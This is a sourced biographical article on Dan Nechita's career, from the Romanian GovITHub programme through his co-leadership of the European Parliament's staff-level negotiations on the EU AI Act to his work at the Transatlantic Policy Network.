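# Dan Nechita: career from the Romanian prime minister's office to the EU AI Act negotiations

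## Education, first jobs and the Romanian prime minister's office, to 2019

Dan Nechita, in full Dan-Flaviu Nechita, is a Romanian policy adviser who worked on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, as a European Parliament staff member. From 2019 to 2024 he was head of cabinet to Dragoș Tudorache, a Member of the European Parliament (MEP). A head of cabinet leads an MEP's personal staff and often handles the office's main legislative files. Tudorache was a co-rapporteur for the AI Act, one of two MEPs who jointly steered the bill through Parliament. Parliament and the Council of member states agreed on the final text in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the European Commission also takes part. Nechita co-led the staff-level talks on Parliament's side. Since 2024 he has been EU Director of the Transatlantic Policy Network, which brings together legislators,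 officials and companies from the EU and the United States. His career is of interest because people in such posts work out much of the wording of EU law, while press coverage mostly follows the politicians who employ them.

There is little evidence for the years before 2019, and most of it comes from biographies published by conference organisers and a professional profile, *Dan Nechita*. He probably supplied the wording of all of them. Two of the biographies, Lexxion's *Dan F. Nechita* and IAPP's *Dan-Flaviu Nechita*, list his American jobs in almost the same phrases, so their agreement confirms little. The evidence is better for 2016, when Romanian newspapers covered the programme he ran for the prime minister. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that reviews governments' promises on transparency, later examined one of the programme's products.

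### Columbia and Washington

Nechita earned a B.A. in economics and political science at Columbia University in New York and an M.A. in international relations at the George Washington University in Washington, D.C. Internetics' *Dan Nechita*, a speaker biography from his time in the prime minister's office, lists the subjects, while later biographies give only the universities and degrees. He was also president of an association of recipients of the Jack Kent Cooke scholarship, an American award, and sat on the board of Columbia's alumni club in Washington.

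Only the profile gives dates for his early jobs. In 2006 he was a full-time intern at ABC News, where he wrote daily for The Note, its online political review, in a team of five under political director Mark Halperin. The team covered the contenders for the 2008 presidential election. The Internetics biography calls him "a reporter and author" there, though he was an intern. In a second internship that year, he organised courses for senior federal officials at the executive education centre of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

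From 2008 to 2010 he was a research assistant at Columbia's Arnold A. Saltzman Institute of War and Peace, working on security and defence for the international relations scholars Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis, Richard Betts and Jack Snyder. In 2010 he moved to the World Security Institute, a think tank, to work on Global Zero, its nuclear disarmament initiative. There he was one of eight people who planned and ran a $4 million summit in Paris with more than 150 participants, including former heads of state, generals and ministers. He then spent four years, until 2014, as a graduate teaching assistant at George Washington University, where he helped teach eight international affairs classes of 40 to 60 students.

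Almost all of this concerned foreign policy and security. The biographies show no sign of technical training or work on digital policy before 2016, and the profile has no entry for the time between the teaching job and his work in the Romanian government.

### Adviser to Dacian Cioloș

Dacian Cioloș, an independent, was prime minister of Romania from 17 November 2015 to 4 January 2017, according to *Cioloș Cabinet*. Nechita joined his staff as a counsellor in 2016 and became a state counsellor later that year. According to Lexxion, his remit was e-governance, digitalisation and cybersecurity. Dordia (2016) independently confirms the first post in *"Digital-Schweitzer" Romania*, a press article of 11 October 2016 that introduced him as the prime minister's adviser on IT systems. The evidence for the state counsellor post is the biographies and the profile, which dates it 2016 to 2017. Since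 Cioloș left office on 4 January 2017, Nechita can have held a post under him for only a few days of that year.

Nechita represented the prime minister's chancellery at public events, more than 20 by his own count. The chancellery was one of two bodies at the centre of the Romanian government. According to the OECD's *Public Governance Review Scan Romania* (2016), the General Secretariat handled legal review, personnel and cabinet meetings, while the chancellery coordinated ministries and checked whether they carried out government policy. The chancellery had a lot to coordinate, because a recent inventory had found 365 separate government strategies with no clear hierarchy among them. As part of this coordination, Nechita ran working groups of several ministries on IT and cybersecurity. He also represented Romania in European Commission working groups on digitising industry and organised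 a forum on the same subject.

Tudorache headed the chancellery in the same government. A lawyer, he had started as a judge in 1997 and between 2000 and 2005 built and led the legal departments of the OSCE and UN missions in Kosovo. According to IAPP's *Dragoş Tudorache*, he then worked on justice and anti-corruption at the Commission's office in Romania and became a Commission official, managing projects such as the Schengen and visa databases. During the migration crisis he led a coordination unit in the Commission's home affairs department. Under Cioloș he also served as communications minister and interior minister. He took over the interior ministry on 6 September 2016, a month before Nechita's main programme got its staff, so it is unclear how long, if at all, Nechita worked directly under him. In CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*,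 an interview with a Washington think tank, Tudorache recalled that his interest in AI began at that ministry, where he read an article about how AI would change government. Neither that interview nor the two men's biographies explain how Nechita came to run Tudorache's office in 2019.

### GovITHub

The government launched the programme, GovITHub, in August 2016 to bring outside programmers into the administration for a few months at a time. By then Romania had spent about €1.5 billion, by Dordia's figure, on computerising its institutions, but the systems mostly did not exchange data. Citizens changing an identity card had to bring copies of their birth and marriage certificates, although the state already held the information.

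Nechita told Dordia that GovITHub had three objectives: mapping the state's IT systems, systemic change and innovation. The mapping stalled early. He had asked every agency for a list of its systems, but said, "We are still waiting for answers". The government had about two and a half months left, so he focused on small new applications that a team could finish in that time.

It was a reasonable choice for an adviser with a deadline, but it did not fix the larger problem. Florin Ilia, general manager of the software company Siveco, told Dordia that his firm had worked on both the education and health systems and could connect them in two working days if asked. Varujan Pambuccian, a member of parliament with a background in IT, blamed officials who regarded data as their own and would not share it. If they were right, the obstacle was the ministries' refusal to share data, which volunteer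 programmers could not overcome.

Recruitment went faster than planned, with more than 1,500 applications arriving in under a month. 150sec reported that the first call was for 100 volunteers and 10 paid staff, but the government took on about 300 volunteers and 20 paid fellows. A committee of IT specialists from the administration assessed the candidates, with advice from a council of business people that included the chief executive of the security company Bitdefender. According to the government communiqué that Secunda TV carried, each fellow received €2,000 a month for six months, and volunteers promised at least eight hours a week.

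More than 100 fellows and volunteers met at the government's headquarters on the weekend of 8 and 9 October 2016 to build prototypes in teams. They produced 12 projects, most of them their own ideas. The next day Cioloș asked them to consider proposals from ministries and agencies as well. According to Gheorghe (2016), in *Ciolos*, he said he wanted them connected to the administration without "excessive bureaucratisation". Nechita's own favourite, a map on which Romanians living abroad could mark where they were, did not make the government's list.

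After that, GovITHub lent fellows to departments that needed software built, which spared the departments slow and expensive public tenders. The permanent IT staff were supposed to learn from the fellows, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM)* (2019), which drew on interviews with a former member and a former state secretary. All the code was open source, so that anyone could inspect and improve it and the state would not depend on one supplier.

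Revista Cariere's *Ce proiecte cu impact național dezvoltă GovITHub*, another government communiqué, listed nine projects under way. They included desprevaccin.ro, a site with reliable information on essential vaccines; consultare.gov.ro, a single site for all draft laws open to public comment; and new modules meant to flag fraud before it happened in MySMIS, the national platform for managing EU funds. By February 2017 the fellows had also produced a voting app for Romanians abroad and a national system for tracking the results of newborns' hearing tests.

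### How large the programme was

The profile lists 16 digital projects worth over €1.1 million, 1,566 participants and 24,409 hours of work for GovITHub. Reports from the time give different numbers, and some of the profile's figures mean less than they seem to.

Sixteen projects is plausible as a final count, given 12 at the start and later requests from ministries. In early 2017, the fellows said in a statement in Romania Insider's *Young IT fellows refuse to work with Grindeanu Government* (2017) that their projects would otherwise have cost the state €1 million. The profile's €1.1 million is probably also the fellows' own estimate of avoided spending. It was not a budget, and the stipends of all 20 fellows for the full six months would have come to €240,000.

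The 1,566 "participants" must include many people who wrote no software, since 11 fellows and some 30 volunteers worked on the nine listed projects. The communiqué in Revista Cariere reported a community of 20 fellows, over 300 volunteers and over 1,000 supporters, a little more than 1,320 people in total. The number of applications, over 1,500, is even closer to 1,566.

Those people had worked about 1,200 hours when the communiqué came out, a twentieth of the total given in the profile. The profile's figure is still possible. Twenty fellows working full weeks from 10 October to the end of January would have worked about 13,000 hours, and 300 volunteers working eight hours a week would have supplied the rest in under five weeks. But the total is unconfirmed, because the profile is its only source.

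### After the change of government

Marius Bostan, a former communications minister and one of GovITHub's initiators, expected any later government to keep the programme going. On the night of 31 January 2017, the new government of Sorin Grindeanu adopted an emergency ordinance that changed the criminal laws. The next day the fellows, four months into their six-month term, announced that they had voted to stop working with the government. They said that the ordinance and the way the government had passed it went against the programme's principles of transparency and civic involvement.

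Many GovITHub projects were still running when the Open Government Partnership's researcher asked in November 2018, though they had never reached full maturity. The European Commission's *eGovernment in Romania* (2018) records no new e-government services in the country during 2017.

The fate of consultare.gov.ro is the best documented, because Romania had promised the site in its Open Government Partnership action plan. A 2003 law requires institutions to publish drafts at least 30 days before adoption, but before the site existed people had to look for them on each ministry's own pages. GovITHub built the site with the chancellery and the ministry for public consultation, and the ministry continued to run it. The partnership's *Romania Mid Term Report 2016 2018* (2020) found the site working well in 2017. It held more than 1,000 drafts from 47 national institutions for the first nine months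 of that year, about 95 percent of the total by the ministry's count. Over 2,000 people subscribed to its weekly newsletter. However, users could filter drafts only by institution and could not follow them after the consultation stage, and a planned mobile app never appeared.

The site did not collect drafts automatically, so someone had to check the ministries' websites by hand every week. In January 2018 the government dissolved the ministry for public consultation, and the General Secretariat took over the site. The secretariat stopped updating the site in April 2018, saying that the manual work was too heavy and that it would rebuild the platform. Ionuț Popa, a former member of GovITHub, agreed that the site needed a redesign but argued that the secretariat should have tested a new version while keeping the old one running. The Open Government Partnership's 2019 review concluded that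 the project had not changed public access to information, although the earlier report had found a clear gain in transparency.

### The chief information officer's office

According to the profile, Nechita also coordinated the creation of Romania's first office for a government chief information officer (CIO), an official who oversees IT across the whole administration.

Romania got its first government chief information officer (CIO), Cristian Cucu, in 2016. Călin Rangu had already called for a government CIO's office in *Călin Rangu*, an interview in Revista Cariere. He proposed that the communications ministry decide which services to digitise, while the CIO's office handled the technical side and made the systems work together. According to Gheboianu's *Cristian Cucu*, Cucu's duties included putting IT policy into practice, designing an overall architecture for the state's systems and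 bringing projects and investments into line with national strategy. These duties were close to the "systemic changes" that GovITHub had no time for.

There is therefore good evidence that the office was created while Nechita was an adviser. The claim that he had a part in it comes from Nechita himself, and Gheboianu's profile of Cucu does not mention him. The office outlasted GovITHub. In December 2019 the American Chamber of Commerce in Romania welcomed a plan to give the CIO central control of digitalisation (*Romania Needs a Centralized Coordination of the Digitalization Agenda*, 2019). DE4A's *CIO Office Govt of Romania* lists a later holder of the post, Marian Murguleț.

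### Smart Everything Everywhere and consulting

After leaving government, Nechita co-founded Smart Everything Everywhere and was its president from 2017 to 2019. Lexxion calls it a think tank that promotes European digitalisation. The profile gives it a narrower aim, Romania's digital transformation, with work on industry, smart cities and the digital state. Neither account lists any publications or results.

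According to Lexxion's biography, Nechita also founded K Street Consulting, a small firm for American companies in the EU, and assessed projects for the European Commission as an outside expert. The profile mentions neither activity. The biography names no clients or projects and gives no dates, so it is unclear whether he did this work before or after he moved to the European Parliament in 2019.

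## Head of cabinet and technical negotiator on the AI Act, 2019–2024

As head of cabinet, Nechita dealt with many files besides the AI Act. Tudorache sat on the civil liberties committee, the foreign affairs committee, its subcommittee on security and defence, and the delegation for relations with the United States. According to Lexxion's biography, written while Nechita held the post, Nechita oversaw all of these. This must mean that he oversaw the office's work on them, since staff do not oversee committees.

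*Dan Nechita*, the professional profile, lists the other files. Tudorache was a shadow rapporteur on the Europol regulation and the Data Act, meaning he followed the bills for his political group while another group led on them. The office also worked on non-binding reports about EU-US relations, EU-NATO cooperation and the use of AI by police and courts, and on the civil liberties committee's opinions on bills that other committees led, including the NIS II directive on cybersecurity and the Data Governance Act. The profile is the only source for most of this list, and it doesn't detail Nechita's work on any of the files.

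He also coordinated Tudorache's work as chair of AIDA, Parliament's special committee on AI. Peter Ide-Kostic, a Parliament official who worked for AIDA, describes its work in *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a collection of interviews and essays. The committee held hearings and did research from September 2020 and delivered a report in December 2021, which the full Parliament adopted in March 2022. Parliament put off its legislative work on the AI Act until AIDA had finished, and the political groups then picked their negotiators from among its experienced members. Lin (2024), in the same collection, overstates AIDA's role by calling it "the organ that crafted the AI Act".

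### Agreeing a text inside Parliament

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt with both product safety and fundamental rights, so two committees shared it under Parliament's joint committee procedure, and each supplied a rapporteur. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, represented the internal market committee, and Tudorache, of the Renew group, represented the civil liberties committee. According to Ide-Kostic, the political groups deliberately gave the civil liberties post to a centre-right politician and the internal market post to one from the left, so that neither side of Parliament would find the result unacceptable. Three more committees had a say over parts of the text.

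The seven political groups tabled thousands of amendments, too many for MEPs to vote on sensibly. In such cases, the rapporteurs' staff redraft an article in a form that several groups might accept, the other groups' staff object or suggest changes, and the MEPs settle what remains. This work, the first half of a technical negotiator's job, was slow. In one week of February 2023, staff held three meetings of several hours each to prepare a five-hour session of the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Table.Media's *Negotiations on AI Act continue* (2023) reported that the session produced no agreed compromises, though participants saw the groups moving closer. The committee vote was postponed from March to May.

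A deal among the political groups that spring made the vote safe. An MEP quoted in Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023) said that every group would have to support the compromise and that none could table alternatives. On 11 May 2023 the two committees adopted the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*.

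### Between the trilogues

The first trilogue took place the same evening. The politicians set out their priorities and gave their staff a broad mandate to work on the whole bill. Four more followed, on 18 July, 2 and 3 October, 24 October and from 6 December. Most of the drafting happened between these meetings.

The staff worked from a table known as the four-column document. Each numbered row holds a small piece of the law. The first three columns give the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's wording, and the fourth is for the draft agreement. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 24 November in a series under the same title, includes a long extract. Green rows hold wording that staff have agreed and politicians need only confirm, yellow rows need further checks, and red rows need a political decision.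 In one red row, on the purpose of the law, Parliament wanted an opening paragraph on human-centric AI and the protection of health, safety, rights, democracy and the environment, while the Council had no such paragraph. The draft agreement kept most of Parliament's list but put the functioning of the internal market first and replaced "the environment" with "sustainability".

Much of the bill went through this way without controversy. By 25 September, according to the Council of the EU (2023), technical meetings had prepared Articles 8 to 12, Articles 70 to 85 and several groups of articles in between for the politicians to confirm.

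For the harder subjects of general-purpose models and police uses of AI, staff first wrote "landing zones", outlines of a possible compromise without legal wording. Under the plan in the Council of the EU's note of 17 October, politicians would discuss these outlines at the next trilogue, and staff would then turn the result into articles. Spain, which held the Council Presidency, then had to get a revised mandate from the member states' ambassadors before it could agree to anything. Parliament's negotiators also had to satisfy their own political groups.

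The fundamental rights impact assessment shows how the trading worked. Parliament wanted everyone who deployed a high-risk system to assess its effect on people's rights beforehand, but the Council's text had no such duty. In November the Presidency told the ambassadors that some version was "absolutely necessary" for a deal. It suggested limiting the duty to public bodies and private companies that provide services of general interest, and letting them skip anything they already had to assess under another law.

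As the last trilogue approached, staff met more often. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* lists six technical meetings between 16 November and 4 December. The trilogue began on 6 December and ended late on 8 December. Eunews (2024) put the talks at 36 hours. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* dates the agreement to 9 December. The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, the two committees on 13 February and the full Parliament on 13 March. Lawyer-linguists then checked it in every official language, the Council gave its final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

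### The rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. It regulated AI systems by their use. Software that sorts job applications, for example, counts as high-risk because of what employers do with it. A language model has no single use, so it was hard to classify. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's work on the AI Act, said that such models do not really fit the Act's risk-based design, according to a machine-made transcript of a talk (Digital Watch, *Unpacking the EU AI Act*, 2024).

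The Council dealt with general-purpose AI first, in a May 2022 French Presidency draft (Council of the EU, 2022) that defined such systems and required their providers to cooperate with companies that built high-risk products on them. Parliament began debating the subject that summer. Tudorache said in an interview in Lin's collection that his side first considered classifying the models as high-risk, then decided in autumn 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to write separate rules.

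The decision may have been less firm than he remembered. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that Benifei and Tudorache proposed in March 2023 that systems like ChatGPT should count as high-risk if they wrote complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. MEPs registered 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most of any month that year, and the high-risk proposal then disappeared from the text. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to the lobbying, but Voss's objection and Tudorache's own account suggest that some in Parliament also doubted that the category suited the models.

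Parliament adopted Article 28b, on "foundation models". According to Inside Privacy (2023), Article 28b required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data for bias, write documentation for companies building on the model, and register the model in an EU database. Providers of models that generate text or images also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

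In October 2023 Tudorache told Fleming-Jones, in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, that he saw no scenario in which these rules would disappear. He thought the open question was which technical criteria would determine the models to be regulated. By then the negotiators were discussing stricter duties for only the most capable models.

France, Germany and Italy nearly upset this. They wanted companies to follow a code of conduct, with no rules for the models in the law itself and no EU sanctions at first. France and Germany argued that binding duties would hurt European start-ups such as the French company Mistral. Talks broke off on 10 November. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, told IAPP that when Parliament's side left the room, he would have put the Act's chance of passing at 10 percent at most.

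The staff met again on 27 November but made no progress on the models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct if it came with binding duties, including testing and cybersecurity for models that posed systemic risks. The Presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. The report does not identify anyone present, so it does not show what Nechita did that day.

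Yet the next day the Presidency sent the ambassadors a draft that included binding duties. According to the Council of the EU's note of 28 November, staff had merged Parliament's Article 28b with the Council's own article on general-purpose systems. Every provider would have to evaluate its model, document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, and a code of practice would be one way to show compliance. Providers of models with systemic risk would have further duties. The ambassadors agreed to the draft on 1 December. Until then the Presidency could not promise Parliament any of this, which may explain why its negotiators had offered so little on 27 November.

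The final Act has the same two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models and have a copyright policy, with lighter duties for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect these models against cyberattack. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) notes that the definition of systemic risk is nearly circular, because it depends on capabilities that match those of the most advanced models.

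The Act therefore presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold. The draft of 28 November set the threshold at 10^26, the figure in the US executive order of the previous month. The final threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models, but it is unclear who asked for the change.

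### Nechita's account

In a November 2024 interview with the podcast DataFramed, Nechita looked back on the negotiations and picked out biometric identification, the definition of AI and its alignment with the OECD's, and transparency about copyright. He was also proud that Parliament "took the lead" on generative AI.

Other evidence supports his choice of subjects. Parliament had voted for a ban without exceptions on live biometric identification in public places, such as facial recognition by police cameras. The Council wanted exceptions for the police, and Tudorache recalled that the dispute lasted until the very end. The final Act has a ban with exceptions, so Parliament gave way on its main demand, though the list of prohibited practices grew from four to eight. Tudorache said in his interview in Lin's collection that Parliament had tried from the beginning to keep the definition close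 to the OECD's wording and had consulted the US standards institute, NIST.

On copyright, Parliament got more than it had proposed. Its text had required a summary of copyrighted training material only for generative models. By 28 November, the requirement covered all training content and every general-purpose model, and the final Act kept it in that form. Google had called the disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement", according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

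His claim about taking the lead is harder to accept as it stands, because the Council's position of 6 December 2022 included rules on general-purpose AI, and the Council adopted it six months before Parliament adopted its own. According to the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses, and the Commission would later specify how. The position was not a hurried response to ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November. Ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November, according to the Council of the EU (2022), and it went to ministers unchanged. These rules also count against Tudorache's stronger version of the claim. He told Euronews (2023) that neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's opening position dealt with foundation models, and later said in Lin's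 collection that the Council had "nothing in their mandate" on them.

Mazzini, who worked for neither side, said that both co-legislators had felt the need to act, in different ways. The difference supports part of Nechita's claim. The Council regulated systems and left the details to the Commission, while Parliament wrote duties for the models themselves into the law, as the final Act does. It would be fair to say that Parliament led on models and that the Council addressed general-purpose AI first.

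Ide-Kostic credits Parliament with less foresight. He points out that AIDA's March 2022 report did not address general-purpose models either, and he calls ChatGPT the main factor in showing that these models needed rules. Tudorache had chaired AIDA and Nechita had coordinated his work there, so their office appears to have recognised the problem during the legislative work, at about the same time as others in Brussels.

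### Two lead negotiators

Nechita's biographies describe his role differently. On two conference pages, both titled *Dan Nechita*, he "was the lead technical negotiator" for Parliament, while in his IAPP biography and his own profile he "(co-) led" the technical negotiations. The conference pages are not carefully written. One, for an event in November 2025, still lists him as head of cabinet, a job he left in 2024.

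IAPP also calls Laura Caroli, Benifei's policy adviser, "the lead technical negotiator". The two uses are compatible because Parliament had two rapporteurs of equal standing, and each one's office needed someone to lead on the text. Caroli did this for Benifei and Nechita did it for Tudorache. "Co-led" is therefore the accurate description of Nechita's role, and "the lead technical negotiator" is misleading if it suggests that he had no counterpart.

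The two politicians are responsible for the positions Parliament took. They chaired the meetings with the other groups, negotiated in the trilogues and answered for the result in public. Their advisers prepared the options and the wording, which can matter a great deal when a dispute is about whether a duty applies to a system or to a model. But it is very hard to tell which of them wrote what. The four-column document lists the origin of each agreed text as "EP Mandate" or "Commission Proposal", never as a person. Parliament's staff also dealt with many other contributors, including the other groups' advisers, the committee secretariats and the Commission. Companies sent in wording too. During the trilogues, Meta gave member states a 134-page table in the same format, with its own suggestions where the draft agreement would normally go.

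Sources disagree about which EU institutions originated the AI Act's two tiers for general-purpose models. Genna, a lawyer in Brussels, credits the Commission and thinks it probably borrowed the idea from the Digital Services Act, which has stricter rules for very large platforms. Bareis (2023) attributes the tiered approach to Parliament and the Spanish Presidency, and Corporate Europe Observatory describes it as Parliament's suggestion.

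## Work at the Transatlantic Policy Network and public explanation of the AI Act, since 2024

Nechita's job as head of cabinet ended in July 2024, along with Tudorache's term. Later that year he became EU Director of the Transatlantic Policy Network (TPN). He also spent part of 2024 explaining the AI Act to companies, which were only beginning to work out what it required of them.

### The Transatlantic Policy Network

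The Transatlantic Policy Network (TPN) includes think tanks and academics as well as legislators and companies, and aims for closer relations between the EU and the United States. It dates from 1991, according to its *TPN Spring Update 2025* (2025). *TPN- Transatlantic Policy Network*, an older description by the Brussels lobbyists' association AALEP, puts the launch in 1992 and says the group works informally and "with a low public profile". When that description was written, TPN's priority was TTIP, a trade agreement that the EU and the United States never concluded.

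The Transatlantic Policy Network's *Now available —Transatlantic Week 2026 Report* (2026) describes its method as "regular informal dialogue and the maintenance of close personal relationships". The network does this through dinners, roundtables, online discussions and an annual week of meetings in Washington. Executives from Microsoft, Intel, Google, Dow and Philip Morris International have spoken or moderated at these events, though that does not make their companies members. SourceWatch's *Transatlantic Policy Network*, an old and critical wiki entry, names ABB and Deutsche Bank as members. The network's account of itself does not mention its funding, so it is unclear how much of its budget comes from companies.

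The visible part of Nechita's job is moderating discussions. The Transatlantic Policy Network's *2025 Events* (2025) lists him once, for the launch of a network for US congressional staff in Washington on 8 January. By March, this network included the chief of staff of one member of Congress and the legislative directors of two others, whose jobs were much like his old one. *2026 Events* (2026) lists three events he moderated: a staff roundtable on 21 April, a discussion with Senator Gary Peters on 5 May about governing AI, including its military uses, and a discussion with Qualcomm's head of government affairs on 15 June about technology regulation.

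The entry for an online discussion on 24 February 2026 lists Bruce Stokes, a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, as EU Director, and TPN's website does the same. This is probably a mistake, because other entries list Stokes as a fellow or a TPN board member, and Nechita as EU Director both before and after that date. TPN's records contain other mistakes. The website gives a different subject for the same discussion and lists one dinner under both May and June. Nechita's latest dated appearance as EU Director is at the Qualcomm event, and the website's listing for it still gave him that title in November 2026. There is no sign that he has left since.

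Critics regard networks of this kind as a way for companies to lobby legislators. A document published by AALEP claims that corporate lobbyists and MEPs "lobby together" through TPN. In *MEP-led lobby organisations*, an article for Transparency International EU, Schmoland (2025) argued that MEPs should not take part in organisations that seek to influence EU policy. She found 31 MEPs involved in such groups, only eight of whom had declared it. She cited the Kangaroo Group and SME Europe as examples but did not mention TPN. Her proposals concern sitting MEPs, so they would not have stopped a former adviser from taking Nechita's job. TPN presents itself as a multi-party forum for discussion. Nechita chaired conversations with company executives at the events, which is not evidence that he lobbied for them.

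### Working groups and appearances

Nechita's biographies also list him as a member of expert AI working groups at the World Economic Forum and the United Nations, but do not name the groups or describe his role.

His public appearances were mostly for people whose employers had to comply with the Act. In 2024 he moderated two panels on enforcement at conferences of IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. The speaker page for a risk managers' conference in November 2025 lists two talks by him, but one reviews "a year in elections", which fits 2024 better than 2025.

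He gave several interviews while still head of cabinet. After the political agreement of December 2023, he took part in a public conversation on the EU's position in global AI policy, which Access Partnership announced in *AI Policy Insights with Dan Nechita*. In Diritto al Digitale's *The Exciting Moments of Final Approval of the AI Act*, a lawyer at DLA Piper interviewed him about the last 36 hours of talks. Transcend's *Field Trips Episode 1, with Dan Nechita*, a video of 9 July 2024, covered the negotiations and his advice to privacy staff. The DataFramed interview of 28 November 2024 is the best evidence of his views.

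### Trust, use and supervision

Nechita told DataFramed that safety rules would help AI spread because people will trust safer systems and use the ones they trust. The Commission makes the same argument. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended regulation as a source of the trust that innovation depends on. The argument is plausible, but nobody can yet test it properly, because most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

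He also explained that a system's risk class depends on its intended use. He argued that the most capable general-purpose models, which don't fit this rule, would need continuing supervision from the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for them.

Events in 2026 support his view. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

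It is less certain that the AI Office can do the job well. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society organisations, two MEPs and several researchers pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the computing power used in training. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, made a similar point about companies assessing themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). Clegg also called the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal does predate ChatGPT, but Parliament's rules for general-purpose models came later.

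Nechita said in the same interview that smaller, less polished models might carry greater systemic risk than the leading ones. If he is right, the Act's computing threshold will miss some of the riskiest models, and the Commission will have to designate them individually. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, since the incidents the Commission asked about involved two of the leading developers. However, problems at small developers may attract less attention.

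### A decision tree for companies

His practical advice was a series of questions that follows the structure of the Act:

1. Does the Act apply to the company at all? It can apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system.
2. Which AI systems does the company make or use? It needs a full inventory.
3. Is any of them meant for a use on the high-risk list, such as hiring or education?
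4. If so, does an exemption apply? The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people.
5. What duties remain? They are heavier for the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, than for the deployer, which uses it.

Nechita gave the example of a model that analyses customers. It is not high-risk when a company uses it to decide who might buy shoes, but it is when someone uses it to assign students to universities. A wrong answer would lose the shoe seller a sale, but it may deprive a student of a university place. The European Commission counts systems that may determine access to education among the high-risk uses.

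Companies still get much the same advice. In *AI Act impune deja transparență firmelor*, a guide for Romanian firms, Munteanu (2026) told them to list the AI functions in software they already use as well as the applications they buy separately. Munteanu also warned that going through the questions once isn't enough. If an online shop's assistant starts by answering questions about delivery and later gains access to orders and a role in settling complaints, the shop has to assess it again, even if the interface has hardly changed.

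In Lin's collection, Jérôme Philippe, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, described the hard case, in which a company sells a product that is not high-risk and a client then starts using it in education or employment. The seller therefore wants to know what its clients do with the product and to restrict those uses by contract, but competition lawyers normally tell suppliers to keep out of their clients' commercial decisions. In Nechita's example, the company that built the shoe-selling model would have this problem if a university bought it.

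Companies that develop models must also determine whether theirs counts as general-purpose. Nechita gave the threshold as one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This fairly summarized the Act's preamble, which uses the same figure for models trained on large amounts of data. In July 2025, however, the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models adopted a different rule of thumb, under which a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

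The two tests can give different results. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with one billion parameters would therefore need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations. Trained on two trillion, it would use only about an eighth of that amount of computation. A developer who relied on Nechita's figure would have been more cautious than necessary with a small language model. A narrow model, such as the guidelines' example of one that only transcribes speech, can also pass the numerical threshold without being general-purpose.

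### Too early and too complex

Philippe objected mainly that the Act came too soon and was too demanding. He called it "maybe too heavy for a nascent industry" and noted that it was 272 pages long. He expected that nobody would comply with it in full, because lawyers who look closely at almost any company find some breach of data protection law, which is simpler. He also expected customers and consumer groups to sue under the Act. Large companies have legal departments to handle compliance and lawsuits, while a start-up must spend its time on its product and investors, so the rules could protect large companies from new competitors.

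The criticism later spread beyond law firms. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called the Act a "source of uncertainty" in September 2025 and joined calls for a pause, according to *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025).

Nechita did not answer Philippe directly, but his general defence of the Act in the DataFramed interview addresses some of the same criticisms. He said that the Act contains exemptions, that its obligations take effect in phases and that it avoids duplicating other EU laws. The exemptions take many systems out of the high-risk class, although a company may need legal advice to know whether its system qualifies, which is part of Philippe's complaint. The other two points depended on how the Act worked in practice, and in 2026 the EU changed the law on both the timetable and the overlap with other laws.

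### The Digital Omnibus on AI

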